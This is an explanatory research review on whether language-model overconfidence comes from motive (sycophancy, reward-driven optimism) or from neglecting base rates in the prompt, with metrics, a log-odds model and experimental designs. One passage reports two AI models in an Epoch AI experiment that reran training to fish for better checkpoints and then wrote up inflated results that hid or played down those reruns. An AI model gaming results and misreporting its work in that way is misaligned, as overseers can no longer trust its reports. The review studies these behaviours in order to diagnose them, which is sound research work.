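# Telling motivated overconfidence apart from context neglect in language models

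## What are the two explanations for an overconfident answer?

Large language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on their own as "agents". People who rely on them need to know how likely an answer is to be right, and the easiest way to get an estimate is to ask the model. But models are often overconfident, meaning that they state a higher probability of being right, or of succeeding at a task, than their results justify. Researchers have measured overconfidence on logic questions, reasoning puzzles and programming tasks.

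In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.2-Codex attempt 100 software tasks, then asked the same model to review each solution and estimate the chance that it worked. The average estimate was 73%, but 35% of the solutions worked.

One explanation for the 38-point gap is motive, meaning that the model has learned to give estimates that please a user or earn reward. The other is neglect, meaning that the model fails to use information in its context about how often such attempts succeed. Either way, the estimate departs from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for combining prior knowledge with new evidence. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring flattery in language models against that rule, mentions neglect of base rates as a familiar departure from it. A single wrong estimate is therefore not enough to tell which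 explanation is true.

Motivated overconfidence is overconfidence that depends on what the model gains from a high estimate, such as approval or a better score. The term does not imply a feeling or a conscious aim.

Motivated overconfidence comes in two forms. Sycophancy is shifting an answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear. For example, a programmer who writes that the patch surely works may get a higher estimate than one who offers no opinion. Reward-driven optimism is a tendency to give high estimates because graders scored them well during training. It would arise in post-training, the stage that turns a text-predicting base model into an assistant. Human raters or a reward model (a second model trained to score answers) grade the model's answers, and training makes highly graded kinds of answer more common. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration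 in Large Language Models*, point out that if people prefer confident assurance, this process may teach a model to report more confidence. Such a model could write 73% even to a user who shows no preference, because its training rewarded high estimates.

Context neglect means giving too little weight to relevant information in the model's input. Here, that information is the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in cases of the same kind. In the coding example it is 35%. Psychologists have documented this error in people since the 1970s. *CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, describes it as ignoring prior probabilities when given diagnostic information.

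### Four ways to miss a base rate

The base rate may be absent from the input. This seems to be the case in the coding example, where the reviewing agent received the task description, the proposed code and read-only access to the repository, none of which records how often GPT-5.2-Codex succeeds. Even a very bad estimate doesn't count as context neglect if the model was never given the base rate.

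Context neglect can take three forms when the base rate is in the input. The model may fail to encode the base rate, so that its activations, the numbers the network computes as it reads, contain no usable trace of it. The model may encode the base rate but not use it, so that a researcher could recover "35%" from the activations even though the estimate is the same as it would have been without that figure. Or the model may use the base rate but give it too little weight.

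The distinction between encoding information and using it has theoretical support. In *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024) distinguish "monitoring", the capacity to encode features that bear on the reliability of an output, from "control", the degree to which those features can influence what the model writes. Their framework comes from the psychology of human judgement and explains base-rate neglect without motivation. They use "base-rate neglect" more broadly than this report does. For example, they include programming forums, where people who don't know a solution usually post nothing, so "I don't know" is rare in the training data. By the definitions above, that base rate is missing rather than neglected.

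Too little weight has an exact meaning. *Two base rates, two weights* (2026), a model of how a learner judges outcomes from cues, defines classical base-rate neglect as a weight below 1 on the prior, the term for how common the outcome is. In terms of odds, the idea looks like this:

odds of success = (strength of the evidence) × (base-rate odds)^w

This is Bayes' rule when w = 1, and the base rate has no influence when w = 0. Suppose that code that looks as good as a given patch is 2.7 times as common among successes as among failures (an invented figure). The base-rate odds are 35 to 65, or 0.54. The estimated chance of success is then 59% with w = 1, 66% with w = 0.5, and 73% with w = 0. A reviewer could therefore read the code competently and still arrive at the figure in the coding example by leaving out the base rate.

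### How researchers elicit confidence

A stated estimate is the probability or confidence level that a model writes. Researchers can get one by asking for a number, such as a probability or a score out of 100, by asking for a verbal category, or by looking for words like "might" and "I don't know" in the answer. With access to the network's outputs, they can instead compute the token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer (a token is a word or a piece of one). Token probability measures how likely a wording is, which may differ from the chance that it is true. It also differs from an internal estimate, which is a probability of being right that researchers can read from the model's activations, whatever the model writes.

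How a model is asked for its confidence changes the result, sometimes drastically. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, short puzzles in which an object is in one of three boxes and the clues rule out either two of them or only one. In the 300 puzzles where the clues left the answer open, the model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it completed a sentence in words, in 27% when the prompt offered "I don't know" as a reply, and in 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5. Some of the jump to 80% may come from the prompt, which requested the score without an answer, so it is unclear which answer a 5 refers to. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that confidence expressed in words has to be converted into numbers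 before it can be compared, and that it may reflect a learned style of communication more than what the model knows.

Token probabilities also depend on the prompt, so they are not a neutral measure of confidence. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They kept each answer fixed and measured its probability, changing only the text before it. The average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, the same answers looked underconfident in 18 with the bare question and overconfident in all 20 with the original prompt. An experiment that adds a base rate to the prompt and changes how the question is asked at the same time will therefore be very hard to interpret.

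### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the tasks to which it gives an 80% chance of success should succeed. Discrimination is the ability to give higher estimates to cases that succeed than to cases that fail. A model can have either without the other, so researchers report several measures.

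Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between the mean estimate and the success rate in each bin of estimates, weighted by the number of cases in the bin. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0, and it depends on both calibration and discrimination. Lower values are better for both ECE and the Brier score. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

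Take 20 tasks, of which 7 succeed. Ten look easy, and 6 of those succeed. Ten look hard, and 1 of those succeeds. Four sets of estimates would score as follows:

| Stated estimates | Average estimate minus success rate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% for every task | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 35% for every task | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 90% for easy-looking tasks, 56% for hard-looking ones | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
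| 60% for easy-looking tasks, 10% for hard-looking ones | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.77 |

A model that always states its average success rate, say 35%, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help someone decide which piece of code to check. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a simulation of 100,000 questions. An estimator that always stated the average success rate, 50% in their data, had an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50. Tests of neglect have to account for this, because a model that merely copies a base rate from its prompt may greatly improve its ECE without getting any better at judging individual cases.

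### Rival explanations

The model may be unable to judge the case. In the coding example the AUROC was 0.58, with a 95% interval from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes the 0.50 expected from guessing. But this inability does not explain why the estimates are high, since a model with no insight into the code could still write 35% if it had that figure. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest that estimates are high because a model bases them on what its training data contain and gets no signal about what the data leave out. The five models they tested, including GPT-3.5 and o1, overestimated their accuracy on newly generated reasoning questions by between 20% and 60%. Stated confidence was nearly the same across the models, even though their accuracy differed widely. This fits the suggestion, but it would also fit a fixed habit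 of giving high estimates.

Another possible explanation is that a model writes high numbers out of habit, whatever the question. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote exactly 100 in 68.4% of cases and was right in 79% of those. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, responses still clustered near the top. Dai and Wang suspect that the frequency of certain numbers in the training text plays a part. Habit is hard to distinguish from motive, because reward-driven optimism would also look like a habit of writing high numbers. The two explanations differ in where the habit came from, which a finished model's responses may not show.

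Question difficulty is the remaining rival explanation. Across 11 models, Michael and colleagues found average confidence of 88% against accuracy of 79%, but the gap depended heavily on how hard the questions were. They built a test called LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. It gives the model a person's sex and current age, then asks it to guess their age at death and state how likely the guess is to fall within a certain number of years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. The models were overconfident when the margin was one year, stating 34.2% on average against a real figure of 9.6%, and underconfident when it was 20 years, stating 80.5% against a real figure of 92.0%.

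This is the hard-easy effect known from research on people, and noise alone can produce it. If confidence follows difficulty only loosely, it will be too high where accuracy is low and too low where accuracy is high. A uniform push towards high estimates would not make models underconfident on easy questions. Coding tasks with a 35% success rate are fairly hard, so some of the 38-point gap is expected without any motive, and a fair test has to compare tasks of similar difficulty. The effect is harder to separate from context neglect. In LifeEval, the estimates respond too weakly to the margin stated in the prompt, which could reasonably be called neglect of context, even if it isn't neglect of a base rate.

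### Why the cause matters

The two explanations call for different remedies. If a model lacks the base rate or underweights it, supplying the figure or making it more prominent should lower the estimate. If the estimate is high because training rewarded high estimates, supplying the figure may have little effect, and developers have to change what training rewards.

*ConfTuner* (2025) trains models with a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is smallest when the model states its true chance of being right. With a true chance of 0.667, the best response is 67%. Under the Brier score, if the true chance is p and the model states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest at q = p. A grader who just likes confident answers gives the best mark at q = 1, whatever p is. If training with such a penalty reduced overconfidence, that would not prove that motive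 had been the cause, because the same penalty also trains a model to use any base rate it had been neglecting.

A full record of a model's work may not show which explanation is right either. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement, yet both write-ups implied success. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance, and their transcripts show that they recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

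The same two explanations are possible for an inflated write-up, although it is not a stated probability. The models had written down the information that undercut their results, so it was available to them and very probably encoded. Either that information had too little influence on the write-up, or the models wrote the kind of report that tends to earn a good score. Owen and Bye consider reward hacking likely, meaning that the models pursued the score at the expense of the task. They add that it is unclear how far the behaviour reflects deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

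## What would each explanation predict?

The odds formula above has a weight for the base rate but no term for motive. Taking logarithms turns its multiplication into addition, which makes room for the missing term:

logit(p) = c + w·logit(b) + v·log(LR) + m·M

Here, p is the stated estimate and b is the base rate. The logit of a probability is the natural logarithm of its odds, so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 1.10 and 25% becomes −1.10. LR, the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. An LR of 2 means the evidence is twice as common among successes as among failures. M is 1 when the prompt gives the model an incentive to give a high estimate and 0 when it doesn't. The constant c covers any bias present in every estimate, such as a habit of writing high numbers.

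An ideal reasoner has c = 0, w = 1, v = 1 and m = 0. Context neglect still means that w is below 1, and motivated overconfidence means that m is above 0. The equation describes how estimates respond to inputs, and the network does not have to compute anything like it.

Without the motive term, this model is standard in behavioural economics. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) uses a 1980 version, the Grether model, to measure how much weight people give to a new signal and to their prior belief.

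### Why one estimate is not enough

Suppose that the base rate is 30% and the LR is 2. The base-rate odds are 3 to 7, the evidence doubles them to 6 to 7, and the right answer is 46%. A model that ignores the base rate is left with odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. A model that weighs everything correctly and then adds m = ln(7/3), about 0.85, because the user wants good news also arrives at 67%. Other base rates separate the two:

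| Base rate | Right answer | Complete neglect (w = 0) | Motivated shift (m = 0.85) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 67% | 34% |
| 30% | 46% | 67% | 67% |
| 60% | 75% | 67% | 87.5% |

A model that ignores the base rate estimates 67% in every row, which is too low when the base rate is 60%. Ignoring a base rate amounts to treating it as 50%, so neglect causes overconfidence only when the true base rate is below 50%. A motive for high estimates raises them in every row. If a model is overconfident about tasks that usually succeed, neglect can't be the whole cause.

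Removing the motive also distinguishes the two explanations. At a base rate of 30%, the motivated model's estimate returns to 46%, while the neglectful model's stays at 67%.

*DIAG* (2026), a method for training language models in mathematics, exposes neglect by changing the base rate in a factory problem. Machine A makes 60% of the items and has a 5% defect rate. Machine B makes 40% and has a 3% defect rate. The model must find the probability that a defective item came from A. A model in training ignored the production shares and answered 5/8, or 62.5%. The right answer is 5/7, about 71%, so the error looks small. The follow-up problem cuts A's share to 1%. Ignoring the shares still gives 62.5%, but the right answer is now 1.66%.

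### Varying the base rate and the motive together

A crossed design varies two factors in all combinations. Here the factors are the base rate and the motive, and the case itself stays the same. The smallest version needs four prompts. An invented model might respond to them like this, again with an LR of 2:

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 18% | 75% |
| Stated estimate without a motive | 40% | 71% |
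| Stated estimate with a motive | 50% | 79% |

We find w by dividing the change in the estimate by the change in the base rate, both in log-odds. Without a motive, the estimate goes from −0.4 to 0.9, a change of 1.3. The base rate goes from −2.2 to 0.4, a change of 2.6, so w is 0.5. We find m by comparing the two stated estimates in one column. At a base rate of 10%, they are −0.4 and 0 in log-odds, so m is 0.4. It is nearly the same in the other column.

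This model has both faults. At a base rate of 10%, neglect raises the estimate from 18% to 40%, and the motive raises it further to 50%. At 60%, the two partly cancel, because neglect lowers the estimate from 75% to 71% before the motive raises it to 79%. A test that used only tasks with high success rates would show overconfidence of 4 points and miss most of what is wrong with the model.

A real experiment needs many cases and repeated answers. A linear regression on the log-odds then gives the coefficients and their margins of error. If the experimenter knows the LR of each case, as in the factory problem, and uses several values of it, the regression also gives v and c. With coding tasks, nobody knows the LR. The usual remedy is to give each task its own constant and estimate w and m from changes within each task. That constant absorbs both the evidence and c, so the experiment cannot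 estimate c separately.

The base rates also have to be believable. If the experimenter tells the model in one prompt that 10% of a set of patches work and in another that 60% of the same set do, at least one of those rates is false. The experimenter could instead build two pools of tasks with true success rates of 10% and 60%, put the same patch in both, and tell the model which pool the patch came from.

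When the prompt doesn't state the base rate, the researcher has to ask the model what it believes the rate is. Random error in that reported belief makes the final estimate appear to respond to it too weakly, which looks like neglect. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* deals with the same problem in people, who had to judge the prior from a grid. It uses the actual prior as an instrument, so that only the part of the reported belief that follows it counts towards the estimated weight on the prior.

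An average weight can also be misleading. In *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (2024), people solving abstract prediction problems gave the base rate an average weight of 0.45, which suggests they typically used about half of it. But only 12% of their answers matched Bayes' rule, and 25% lay between Bayes' rule and complete neglect. The largest group, 57%, lay outside that range, so no weight between 0 and 1 could produce them. Researchers who test language models should therefore look at the individual answers before they interpret w.

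### What each kind of test should find

Changing the prompt is the cheapest test, but it isn't the only one. Researchers can compare versions of a model from different stages of training. They can train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that reads a quantity from the model's activations. Or they can perform an ablation, which means removing or neutralising one part of a prompt, training process or network to see what changes. In pure cases, where the model has one fault and no other, the two explanations predict the following:

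| Test | If the cause is neglect | If the cause is motive |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt: raise the stated base rate | The estimate rises too little | The estimate rises as much as Bayes' rule requires |
| Prompt: remove the reason to please | No change | The estimate falls to the right answer |
| Prompt: make a low base rate more prominent | The estimate falls towards the right answer | The upward shift remains |
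| Training: compare the model before and after training for reward | w is low; c and m stay the same | c or m rises |
| Training: reward accuracy instead of high estimates | Any improvement comes from a rise in w | c or m falls |
| Probe: look for the base rate in the activations | Absent, or present with too little effect on the estimate | Present, with its full effect |
| Probe: look for an internal estimate | About as high as the stated one | Lower than the stated one |
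| Ablation: delete the base rate from the prompt | Little change | The estimate loses the base rate's full effect |
| Ablation: neutralise the part of the network that responds to approval or reward | No change | The estimate falls to the right answer |

The predictions in the first two rows, which make up the crossed design, are the firmest because they follow directly from the equation. The others need further assumptions. For example, training for reward may raise a model's internal estimate along with its stated one, and a probe would then find no gap even though motive caused the overconfidence. Training also changes how well a model reads its prompt, so w may change at the same time as c and m.

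### When a motive works through neglect

The equation treats neglect and motive as separate, but a motive could also cause neglect. If a high estimate would please the user, the model may give a 10% base rate less weight than it otherwise would. Adding the term k·M·logit(b) allows for this. The weight on the base rate is then w without the motive and w + k with it, and k is negative if there is motivated neglect.

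Suppose that a model reasons perfectly without a motive and ignores the base rate completely with one. With an LR of 2, its estimate would then be 67% whenever the motive is present. At a base rate of 60%, the motive would lower the estimate from 75% to 67%, which is strange for a motive that favours high estimates. It seems more plausible that the model would neglect base rates selectively, ignoring low ones and using high ones. Its estimates would then be 67%, 67% and 75% at base rates of 10%, 30% and 60%. A straight-line regression on these estimates gives k = −0.85 and m = 0.27, which looks like a mixture of motivated neglect and a plain motivated shift. Only tests with base rates on both sides of 50%, and preferably more than two base rates, would show that the relationship isn't a straight line.

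People seem to make more errors when the errors can justify selfish behaviour. *Motivated Errors* (Exley and Kessler, 2022) reports this pattern in three sets of experiments with 5,432 participants. Participants made mistakes in addition when the mistakes helped to justify selfishness, but not when the experimenters removed the selfish motive, so they could evidently add. Exley and Kessler think people act confused because confusion is a good excuse for selfishness.

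They also studied correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping sources as independent, and anchoring, which means relying too heavily on a starting figure. Selfish motives made these errors worse in some conditions and milder in others. Selective neglect would produce this pattern, which would be hard to explain if a motive simply made people careless. Auer, Ulasik and Holzmeister (2024) regenerated every result in the 2024 journal version from the original data and code, but they could not fully test how robust the results are because essential participant-level data were missing.

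In *Motivated mislearning*, Bolte and Fan (2024) gave participants signals that might be redundant, either about their own performance on an IQ test or about a neutral topic with no bearing on their self-image. If motive drives correlation neglect, people should treat good and bad news about their IQ differently, both when they judge whether the signals are redundant and when they update their beliefs. This difference should be absent for the neutral topic. A similar test for a language model could ask two questions with the same base rate and evidence, one about the model's own work and one about a factory machine. The wording would have to match closely, because a model may know more about its own work than about the machine.

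Motivated neglect also makes the practical distinction between the explanations less clear. Making the ignored figure more prominent might work for a while, but the motive causing the neglect would remain, and the model might then neglect other unwelcome information.

### How economists isolated wishful thinking

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues (2022) ran four experiments with 1,116 people to test whether fear of a bad outcome distorts what people believe they have seen. In the first, 60 participants saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. If it tilted in one of the two directions, they had a one-in-three chance of receiving a mild electric shock. Their answer did not affect the shock, and they could win money for accuracy, so they had an incentive to report what they saw.

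The experimenters then switched which direction signalled the threat. The same kind of pattern was therefore sometimes threatening and sometimes harmless, so any general preference for answering "left" cancelled out. Accuracy was 72.3% for harmless patterns and 68.6% for threatening ones. The other three experiments used the loss of money instead of a shock, and the gaps were 17, 4.4 and 8.5 percentage points. Averaged over all participants, accuracy was 78.0% for harmless patterns and 69.7% for threatening ones.

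In the log-odds equation, these experiments measured m. They compared motives at the same strength of evidence, but they did not vary the base rate, so they could not measure w. They also varied the strength of the evidence, and the motive mattered more when the evidence was weak. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for hard ones. Part of that difference would appear even with a constant m, because a given shift in log-odds changes a probability most when it is near 50%. But at the accuracy levels the experimenters aimed for, a constant m would make the gap only about 1.5 times as large for hard patterns as for easy ones. So m probably depends on the evidence, and testing a language model only on clear-cut cases could miss a motive that matters in doubtful ones.

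Raising the stakes turned out to be a poor test for motivated error. The economists Bénabou and Tirole argue that motivated beliefs respond to costs, benefits and stakes, which suggests that a larger reward for accuracy should shrink a motivated error. Engelmann and colleagues raised the accuracy bonus up to 200-fold. Participants took longer and said they concentrated more, but in the first three experiments their wishful thinking did not decrease. It also did not increase significantly when the possible loss rose from 10 pence to £5.

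The fourth experiment showed one way incentives could help. Participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, so they could count them. About 40% of participants counted more often when the bonus was high, and these participants became more accurate and less wishful. The bonus seems to have worked by leading them to gather better evidence. Promising a language model a reward for accuracy is therefore unlikely to show whether its overconfidence is motivated or comes from neglecting context. If its estimates don't change, the overconfidence may still be motivated, and if they improve, the model may only have made more use of information it had been neglecting.

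### When a motive carries information

David Melnikoff and Nina Strohminger argued in 2024 that wishful thinking can be compatible with Bayes' rule. On their account, setting a goal gives people emotional experiences that they treat as evidence, and this evidence tends to favour the conclusion that suits the goal. Two groups with the same prior beliefs but opposite goals can then see the same facts, apply Bayes' rule correctly, and reach opposite conclusions. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, describe these emotional experiences as "hidden information" that drives the change in belief across five experiments.

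In the log-odds equation, this would be a second LR that appears only when M is 1. A researcher who left it out would find m above 0 and diagnose a bias in someone who was reasoning correctly from everything available to them. But feelings may not deserve to count as evidence, since a feeling that always supports the goal provides little information about the world.

The same problem can arise with a language model, whether or not it has feelings. A programmer who writes that the patch surely works may have run it, so it may be reasonable for the model to raise its estimate. Measuring m requires a prompt that changes the model's incentive to give a high estimate without changing what it can infer about the patch. "I hope it works" does this better than "I'm sure it works". Telling the model that a grader gives high marks for high estimates, whether or not the patch works, is better still,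 although the model may then take this as an instruction to give a high estimate.

### Other ways to misread the coefficients

Reward-driven optimism may be active in every prompt, whether or not the user says anything hopeful. In that case M is effectively always 1, so m can't be separated from c, and the crossed design gives m = 0. A harmless habit of writing high numbers would give the same result. Distinguishing the optimism from the habit requires comparing models trained with different rewards, or one model at different stages of training.

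Effects are hard to detect when estimates are near 100%. With a base rate of 60% and an LR of 20, the right answer is 96.8%, and the motivated shift of 0.85 in log-odds raises it to only 98.6%. A model that tends to give round numbers may give the same answer, such as 95% or 100%, in both cases. An estimate of exactly 100% also has infinite log-odds, so the researcher has to replace it with a lower number. The choice of number is arbitrary but can change the result, because 99% is 4.6 in log-odds and 99.9% is 6.9, a difference almost three times the size of the motivated shift. Experiments work best with cases where the right answer is roughly between 20% and 80%.

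A reluctance to state extreme probabilities can look like neglect. If a model reasons correctly and then halves the log-odds before it writes a number, both w and v will be 0.5. The model has no specific problem with the base rate, because the evidence loses just as much weight. Only an experiment that also varies the LR can show this.

A different mistake may also affect the estimate of w. *Two base rates, two weights* points out that Bayes' rule requires a correction for how common the evidence is, as well as for how common the outcome is. Suppose that 80% of good patches and 40% of bad ones pass a test, so a pass has an LR of 2. If 30% of patches are good, then 24% of all patches are good and pass, and 52% pass in total. Dividing 24 by 52 gives the correct 46%. A model that forgot to divide would write 24%, and with a base rate of 60% it would write 48% instead of 75%. These estimates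 are too low, so the mistake can't explain overconfidence. But they give w = 0.86, which suggests mild neglect even though the model used the base rate in full. A stated probability can reveal the missing division, but a forced choice between "works" and "fails" for the same patch can't.

Finally, the model may have a good reason to give a base rate little weight. In *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, the philosopher Levi (1996) criticised a review of the psychological research for paying too little attention to whether one is required, or only permitted, to equate a probability with a base rate. Levi also stressed that the precision of a base rate interacts with the choice of reference class, the group of cases to which the case at hand belongs. If an agent completes 35% of its coding tasks but 80% of its one-line fixes, 35% is the wrong starting point for a one-line fix. A still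 narrower class may fit the case better but contain only five past attempts, which makes its success rate very uncertain. The experimenter can reduce the problem by telling the model that the case is a random draw from the stated class and leaving out details that point to a narrower one. Without those precautions, a w below 1 may reflect a sensible judgement about which base rate applies.

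## Do models use a base rate that is in front of them?

The simplest way to test for context neglect is to vary the base rate in the prompt and keep everything else the same, including what the user seems to hope for. A researcher can add a base rate, delete it, move it to a more prominent place or change its value.

A model whose estimate follows the base rate may have copied it rather than reasoned with it. In the earlier example with a base rate of 30% and an LR of 2, a model that copies the base rate answers 30%, but the correct answer is 46%. If the evidence is uninformative, the correct answer is the base rate, so copying also gives the right answer. A good test therefore varies the strength of the evidence as well as the base rate.

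Models can also rely too much on their prompts. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 arithmetic problems with misleading explanations. Its average confidence rose from 74% to 93%, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. GPT-4o became slightly less confident on the same kind of problem, but its stated confidence was still 88% and its accuracy was 17%.

### Neglect when nobody has a stake

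Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested six models on a variant of a famous psychology experiment. The prompt concerned 100 professors, either 75 in computer science and 25 in the humanities or the other way round. It gave a description of one of them, Jason, picked at random, and asked for the probability that Jason was a computer scientist. The description is equally strong evidence in both versions, so raising the share of computer scientists from 25% to 75% should multiply the odds by 9. These are the estimates of three of the models:

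| Model | Share of computer scientists | Uninformative description | Description fits computer science | Description fits the humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 75% | 78% | 24% |
| | 25% | 25% | 74% | 24% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 75% | 75% | 76% | 21% |
| | 25% | 25% | 65% | 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75% | 71% | 89% | 24% |
| | 25% | 27% | 76% | 20% |

When GPT-4o had no other information, it gave the base rate as its answer. When the description fitted a stereotype, the base rate made almost no difference to its answer. In the log-odds equation, the six models' answers for stereotyped descriptions imply a w between 0 and 0.43. The human averages that Li and Rui collected from older versions of the experiment imply a w of about 0.4.

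Motive is a poor explanation for this neglect, because nobody in the prompt gains anything if Jason is a computer scientist. So models can neglect a base rate without a motive. The models had also encoded the base rate. Replacing "indicate" with "compute" in the question could be enough to make them work through Bayes' rule, which they could not have done otherwise.

When the prompt did not include the base rate, the models recalled it unreliably, which is a different problem from context neglect. When asked directly, GPT-4o put the share of graduate students in agricultural and veterinary science at 2% to 4%, but it recalled figures between 10% and 30% while judging whether a particular person belonged to that group.

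More recent models seem to do the arithmetic very well when a prompt sets it out. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) uses a task in which the prompt gives the prior and the contents of urns of coloured chips. In nine of ten configurations, the models combined the evidence correctly to within rounding. Li and Rui also found that the best models of 2024 did well on problems that supplied every number Bayes' rule needs. Neglect may therefore depend more on whether the prompt looks like an exercise that calls for the rule than on whether a model can apply it.

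### Why famous problems are a poor test

*Two base rates, two weights* identifies the classic demonstrations of base-rate neglect in people as Kahneman and Tversky's 1973 prediction studies and the cab problem, which Bar-Hillel analysed in 1980. Textbooks and websites explain the answers, so a model may have seen these problems and their solutions many times in training.

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked several families of older models ten classic questions about beliefs. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the older Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two. Bini and colleagues suspect that larger models are better at identifying statistical truths because they have more training data and computing power. But more training data also means more copies of the questions, and a larger model can memorise more of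 them.

There is good evidence of such recall on other tests. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four well-known psychological questionnaires and found that models could accurately recall the items and understood how they are scored. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), rewording the questions of a popular knowledge test lowered the accuracy of six models by 7 percentage points on average, and by almost 20 points in law and ethics.

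A model can solve the cab problem, a standard base-rate exercise, from memory and still ignore the success rate of its own code. Changing the numbers makes a memorised answer wrong, but a memorised method will still work. A new setting that doesn't resemble an exercise is a harder test, and it is closer to what happens when a user asks whether a patch works.

*CogBias* draws its base-rate questions from a dataset that also covers anchoring, sunk costs and a preference for the status quo. It reports one result for the whole group, which can't show how a model treats base rates.

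### Too little weight before post-training, too much after

A model can also give a base rate too much weight. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters whether a human or an AI had written each German text in a set. The prompt stated that AI had written either 20% or 80% of the texts in the study. The texts were the same in both conditions, so changing the stated rate from 20% to 80% should have raised the log-odds of "AI" by 2.77 for every text. Laubrock calculated the log-odds from the model's probabilities for the two answers, not from a number the model wrote.

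Before post-training, the models neglected the base rate, moving their answers by 6% to 51% of the ideal amount. After post-training, five of the six moved their answers by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. The exception, OLMo 3 Think, hardly changed.

Giving a base rate too much weight, unlike neglecting it, makes a model overconfident about tasks that usually succeed. For example, with a weight of w = 2 and no other evidence, a base rate of 80% becomes an estimate of 94%.

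The size of the effect is uncertain, however. Laubrock reran the test on three model families with the human share named first, and the shift in the post-trained Gemma 3 4B fell by almost half, though it was still twice the ideal. The post-trained models also gave more extreme log-odds in general, so individual texts moved their answers further too, and v in the equation may have risen along with w. Relative to the differences between texts, the base rate gained influence in five of the six families with the original wording, but in only one of the three with the human share named first.

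Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a conjecture by Li and Rui. A reward model is trained on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, with no information about how common each kind of answer is. Li and Rui suggest that training with such a model teaches a language model to rely on striking features and ignore base rates. But post-training as a whole led Laubrock's models to give the base rate more weight. The tasks and models differ, so the conjecture may still be right for descriptions like Jason's.

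### Debaters who know that their chance is 50%

Unlike these experiments, *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) asked models about their own chance of success. Each of ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, debated a copy of itself on six policy questions. After each of its three speeches, a model placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two copies' estimates should average 50%.

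Prasad and Nguyen told the models that their opponent was equally capable, but the models' average confidence that they would win started at 64.1% and rose to 75.2%. In another version, the researchers told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. Their confidence then started at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%.

The extra 14 points in the opening estimates must come from something other than neglect of the base rate, even though information appeared to correct them. Ignoring a base rate amounts to treating it as 50%, which is the right figure here. The models may have assumed a higher base rate, such as one based on a general impression that they argue well. They may have overrated their own speech, which they had just written when they placed the opening bet. Or they may have tended to give high estimates in general, whether from habit or from reward.

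The drop to 50.0% shows that stating the answer directly overrides all of these influences. It doesn't show that the models reasoned with the figure, because copying it would give the same result. It also doesn't rule out reward-driven optimism, since a model may have learned both to sound optimistic and to repeat a number the user supplies. To separate copying from combining, the experimenter could pair a model with stronger and weaker opponents and state the true win rate against each, such as 30% or 70%.

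The average of exactly 50.0% is also partly a coincidence, because some models departed from 50% in opposite directions. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36% and GPT-4o-mini averaged 57%. o3-mini opened at 50% in all 12 of its bets, which looks like copying.

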